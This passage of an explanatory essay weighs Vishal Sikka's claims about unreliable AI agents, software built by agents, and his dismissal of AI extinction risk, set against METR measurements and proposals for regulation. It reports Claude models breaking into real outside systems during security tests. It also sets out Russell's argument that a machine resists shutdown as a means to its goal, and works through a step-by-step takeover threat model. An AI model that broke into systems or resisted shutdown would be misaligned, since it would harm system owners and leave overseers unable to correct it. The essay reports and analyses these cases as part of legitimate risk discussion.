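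There is little public evidence that Vianai's products do this well. YesPress lists a partnership with the IT services company Tata Consultancy Services and availability on Google Cloud. These show that other companies were willing to offer the product, but not how often it catches an error. The obvious test would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without hila, then count how many wrong answers reached the user and how many right answers the software blocked. No independent test of this kind appears to be public.

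### What agents could do by late 2026

Sikka's remark to Wired needs testing against what agents have done since. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise. A four-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may finish them much faster.

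The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, gave a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Agents can now do work that would take a skilled person more than three working days. The figures are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed, but the horizon has clearly grown.

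OpenAI published figures from its own research that same month, in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the estimate concerns real work, and a company trying to impress customers might have preferred a figure above half.

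These results are impressive evidence of capability, meaning that an agent can do a task at least some of the time. Reliability means that a user can count on it to do the task on any given attempt. At a 50% success rate, a company that hands over a task has even odds of success and doesn't know the outcome until somebody checks. If a project needs five such tasks to succeed, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five do is 1 in 32. For many businesses, METR's horizon at 99% success would be more relevant, and it would be shorter than 27 hours.

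An unreliable agent can still be very useful if checking is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and the person then does the task from scratch, the average cost is c + (1 − p)T hours of human time. The agent saves time only if c is less than pT:

- For a 27-hour task at 50% success, checking must take less than 13.5 hours.
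- For a three-hour task at 46% success, it must take less than about 83 minutes.

This simple model leaves out the cost of running the agent and the possibility that the check misses some failures. It also gives a failed attempt no value, though a person might be able to repair it. But it shows why a success rate that is good enough for one job can be useless for another.

With an automatic check, a company can also let the agent retry the tasks it fails. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is about one in a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, though. A model with a 50% success rate might solve half the tasks every time and the other half never. Retrying would then not help, although the check would still show which tasks had failed.

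Checking has helped most in mathematics. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, after about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A computer has checked the proof. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. The proof checker Lean has certified that proof, and human experts have also gone through and understood it, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

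These cases count against the view that checking is generally harder than doing. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find the proofs, but a computer could check them step by step. The agents did not need to be reliable, since one correct proof was enough and the checker could reject the failures. People still had to decide what was worth proving. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and in November two mathematicians released another AI-assisted proof that needs no such force. A proof checker can confirm both, but people have to judge which result matters more.

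The 2026 record supports Sikka's practical advice more than it supports the sentence Wired quoted. Agents are still too unreliable to work unchecked on many important tasks. But OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and the Sikkas' paper doesn't show where such improvement must stop, so nobody can yet say there is "no way" for agents to become reliable enough for a particular job.

### Software built by agents

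Hang Ten Systems, Sikka's new company, depends on agents being able to write business software, where mistakes can be expensive. In a blog post quoted by Channel Dive, Sikka described the ingredients as "agentic code generation", a library of reusable skills and a bench of "FDEs", or forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with a customer. The work includes finance, human resources and migrating companies between versions of SAP's software. Business Today's *It is time to ride this wave* (2026) named the healthcare group Fresenius as a customer.

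This may be consistent with Sikka's warnings. An agent that writes a payroll program is safer in one respect than an agent that calculates everyone's pay each month. Engineers can test the program before anyone uses it, and conventional software will then apply the same rules every time. Any mistake in the program will also repeat, but the program stays the same, so engineers can inspect it.

Continuously changing software, as the company offers to do, makes checking harder because each change can introduce new errors. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) gives the conclusion of a June retreat of senior software engineers and executives: "Code generation is no longer the bottleneck — verification is." Agents were producing code much faster than teams could come to trust it. An engineer who spends a fifth of the week reviewing code cannot review ten times as much, because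 that would take two full weeks of work each week.

The participants favored cheap, fast tests whose results people can understand. Characterization tests record what an existing system does, so engineers can check whether its replacement behaves the same way. In mutation testing, engineers plant errors to see whether their tests catch them. These methods suit projects that replace old business systems, where Thoughtworks also saw the clearest near-term value. They are less useful for a new system that has no earlier version to compare against. Characterization tests can also preserve the old system's mistakes, such as a wrongly calculated tax.

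Somebody also has to be able to judge the tests. In several sessions at the retreat, participants worried that junior engineers will not develop this ability if their senior colleagues work only with agents. The participants agreed that somebody needs to be accountable for the systems around agents, but did not agree on who that should be.

Hang Ten has said much more about speed and cost than about checking. Chaddha, whose firm, Mayfield, led the investment, promised software "at a fraction of the cost and time" without explaining who would check it. Mayfield also expects the company's growth to outpace its headcount, Channel Dive reported. That could work if automated tests do most of the checking, but otherwise each engineer will have more software to check. Hang Ten's engineers may well review everything carefully, but the public descriptions are too vague to tell.

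Sikka's companies have a commercial interest in this argument. In the 2025 paper, the Sikkas cited Vianai's own website among the "rigorous approaches" that might compensate for the limits of language models. They also thanked Navin Budhiraja and Sanjay Rajagopalan, then at Vianai, for advice and criticism, and both are now on Hang Ten's leadership team. This interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and Harmonic and OpenAI also have products to sell. Customers should ask Hang Ten for the same evidence Sikka would want from any other seller of AI: how many errors its agents make, how many its checks catch, and who is responsible for the rest.

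## Sikka on AI safety, AGI and warnings of human extinction

Sikka worries about what unreliable agents could do both inside a company and in the wider world. In February 2026 he called AI safety "an existential issue", and in September he called the idea of AI ending humanity "nonsense". The two statements are compatible, but the limits of language models do not justify that much confidence that humanity is safe.

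### Sikka's statements since 2023

Sikka's earlier warnings were about what people would do with AI. In March 2023 American Bazaar (2023) quoted Sikka on "massive disinformation campaigns at very low cost", which could sway elections or stir up violence against particular groups. Later that year Camille Morhardt, who hosts Intel's InTechnology podcast, said Sikka saw the danger less in AI's intelligence than in how quickly it allows extraordinarily harmful things to happen. Morhardt's guest, Navin Budhiraja of Vianai, agreed and gave the example of fake videos. Anyone with a laptop, a few photographs and a voice sample could show a person doing and saying things that never happened.

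By 2026 Sikka's concern had moved to AI agents. In the summit speech of 19 February, which Digital Watch transcribed, Sikka said that "swarms of agents can be made to do completely reckless things" and that people don't yet have ways to understand or deal with this. Sikka still thought people could solve the problem, because they have managed to do so with nuclear power for more than 80 years.

NDTV's *Best Way To Predict Future Is To Invent It* seems to date from the same week, since Sikka mentions a call for AI governance that India's prime minister had made "this week". Sikka told the broadcaster that giving agents control of computer or messaging systems at great speed and scale could have "catastrophic consequences". He also worried about autonomous drones and other weapons, because it is unclear who is accountable for what they do and no standard ethical framework covers them. The article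 mentions no proposal to ban or limit such weapons.

That week Sikka also called talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "nonsense". AGI is a proposed AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sikka ended the summit speech with a dig at the same idea, hoping people would make a life for themselves and others, and "not some artificial life or some artificial general life".

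Sikka's remark about extinction appeared in Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* on 20 September 2026. He said the warnings were coming from people in "elite frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models, and added, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is".

Sikka has been less specific about regulation. In the NDTV interview, he asked for "the right guardrails", supported the prime minister's call, and rejected the idea that "a chosen few" should dictate how AI works. These positions do not specify what a law should require. It is also unclear whether he supports slowing AI development, which was the main dispute over AI policy that September.

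### Reckless use or a machine that takes over?

These statements are consistent if Sikka fears the careless or malicious use of unreliable systems but rejects the idea of a machine that takes over. Most of the evidence fits this reading. People cause the harm in the examples from 2023, and the swarms in the summit speech "can be made to" act recklessly, which suggests that somebody makes them do so. Sikka also told NDTV that models which seem to protect themselves in tests are only imitating patterns in their training data and "have no idea what testing or self-protection actually means".

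It is less clear what Sikka meant by "existential". The word could mean a threat to human existence, but he had just been discussing what stops companies from using AI, so it could also mean that the technology has no future unless it is safe. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) described the warning slightly differently, as a concern that swarms might behave unpredictably without robust controls. In that version, swarms could cause serious harm even if nobody intended it.

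This has since happened on a small scale. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Malicious use has grown too. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Morhardt had reported Sikka saying something very close to this three years earlier.

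Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, relayed an Axios report that some executives at the leading labs expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable.

The sources support this reading, and events have supported Sikka's fears, though they give less support to his confidence about the worst case. If nobody yet knows how to understand or deal with swarms of agents, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure how bad the worst case would be.

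### From limits to low risk

The most natural argument for Sikka's confidence would start from the 2025 paper:

1. Language models have fixed limits on what they can compute. (This is the Sikkas' claim.)
2. Taking control away from people would require abilities beyond those limits. (This is a reconstruction.)
3. Future AI systems will have the same limits. (This is also a reconstruction.)
4. Therefore AI will not take over, and talk of extinction is mistaken.

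Sikka may not accept the reconstructed premises, but the argument doesn't work without them.

People have computational limits too, and they have often seized power without needing to solve problems such as finding the shortest route through 60 cities. The argument would have to identify something that a takeover requires and a language model cannot do, which the paper doesn't attempt. Sikka also accepts that other components can overcome the limits of a "pure LLM", and these would presumably work for an attacker as well as for an accounts department.

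An AI agent's unreliability doesn't offer much protection against ordinary attacks, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a company needs nearly all its invoices to be right. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into any given system, and the attempts are independent, it has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one of 500.

A takeover would be harder than a break-in, which lends Sikka's view some support. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and a mistake at any of them would alert people who could stop it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the plan only 37% of the time, and a real plan might need thousands of steps. But with 99.9% accuracy at each step, the agent would complete the same 100 steps 90% of the time. This protection therefore weakens as models improve, and METR's measurements show them improving very quickly. Zvi (2026),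 in *AI #195*, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and also that they might not.

An interviewee in Warrier (2026), *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, offered a related defense, that "a long set of decisions" has to come before anything happens in the real world. That is reassuring as long as people make the decisions, but companies are now handing many of them to agents, the practice Sikka warned NDTV about.

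The premise about future systems fits worst with Sikka's other views. At the summit, Sikka urged India to "leapfrog" today's AI and build a next generation that better understands the physical world. Sikka also wants AI to use far less energy, and contrasted a 720-megawatt data center being built in California with the human brain and nervous system, which run on 15 to 20 watts. The data center will draw as much power as 36 million brains at 20 watts each. If engineers closed even a small part of that gap, the same building could run many times as much AI. Sikka presents this as an opportunity, and it may be one, but hoping for it is hard to reconcile with the premise if our safety depends on AI staying limited.

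In 2018, Sikka predicted that machines would outdo people at any precisely stated task. That is also hard to reconcile with calling AGI nonsense, because such machines would meet many definitions of AGI. Perhaps Sikka objects to the hype, or to the idea that a machine could decide for itself which problems matter. Both objections are reasonable, but neither implies that very capable machines are impossible.

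The argument also covers only takeover. A group that wanted to cause mass death could use AI to help design a pathogen, for example. This would be an extreme case of the misuse that Sikka has warned about since 2023.

### The case for taking extinction seriously

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the opposing case in February 2026. Forster reported in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that Russell thinks the heads of the biggest AI companies understand that super-intelligent systems could one day overpower people. Russell says these companies are in an arms race, so he wants governments to act together to restrain them.

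Russell's older work also counters Sikka's point about imitation. Russell has long argued that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is off, so avoiding the switch helps it do the job. Its owner would have much the same trouble turning it off whether the robot understood self-protection, worked it out as a means to an end, or copied it from science fiction.

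In September the argument reached a much wider audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction within a decade. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. So Sikka and Hubinger may disagree less about today's systems than about those built over the next ten years.

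In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared humanity to a young civilization that has to survive its own technology. The essay is about overcoming the risks as well as confronting them. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the heads of rival companies supported the call.

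Skeptics reply that the probabilities are guesses. Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that no one knows whether AI is about to end humanity, least of all the people proclaiming it. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the odds are "not zero" but was wary of giving a percentage. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’* that Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the risk "extremely small" and a slowdown "unrealistic".

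They are right that these numbers are guesses. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves and thousands of reactor-years of operation, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Sikka has the same problem, because "nonsense" is also an estimate, and a very low one. Even if Hubinger's 10% is a hundred times too high, a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average. To dismiss the subject, Sikka would need a good argument that the risk is much smaller still.

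Sikka's remark about the labs' "reasoning" implies that they may have another motive. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also suspect that the leaders' motives are self-serving, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Commercial interests don't all favor warning about AI. Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive advised in September, "Run as fast as you can." Sikka himself sells AI to large companies. Coxon, a researcher, resigned in protest, which is hard to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic.

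### Nuclear power as a model

Sikka also admires nuclear power as an industry, and told NDTV that India's aim of a tenfold increase by 2047 is "a really powerful and right goal". Reactor safety depends heavily on governments, rather than operators, deciding what is safe. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before it can run. It also stations inspectors at operating plants and requires operators to report emergencies within an hour.

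By late 2026 AI had weaker versions of all these:

- **Licensing.** Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. The plan is voluntary on paper. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and Lawfare (October 2026) described the result as a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".
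- **Inspectors.** Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed the company's promise to accept outside evaluators. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).
- **Incident reports.** California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Agents can do a lot of damage in 15 days.

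More rules could close these gaps, but other differences would remain. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied by anyone once its developer has released it, and licensing the largest developers would not get those copies back. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models.

The nuclear industry also learned much of what it knows from accidents. Regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Learning this way works only if people survive the accidents. If Russell and Hubinger are right about the worst case with AI, there might be nobody left to tighten the rules, so the comparison can't show that warnings of extinction are nonsense.

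The nuclear comparison also implies much stricter regulation than the word "guardrails" suggests. A nuclear regulator can refuse to let a reactor start. Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed comparable powers for AI, including outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government authority to block risky training. If Sikka wants AI to be as safe as nuclear power, Amodei's plan is closer to what is needed than anything Sikka has proposed, even though Sikka rejects the fear behind the plan.
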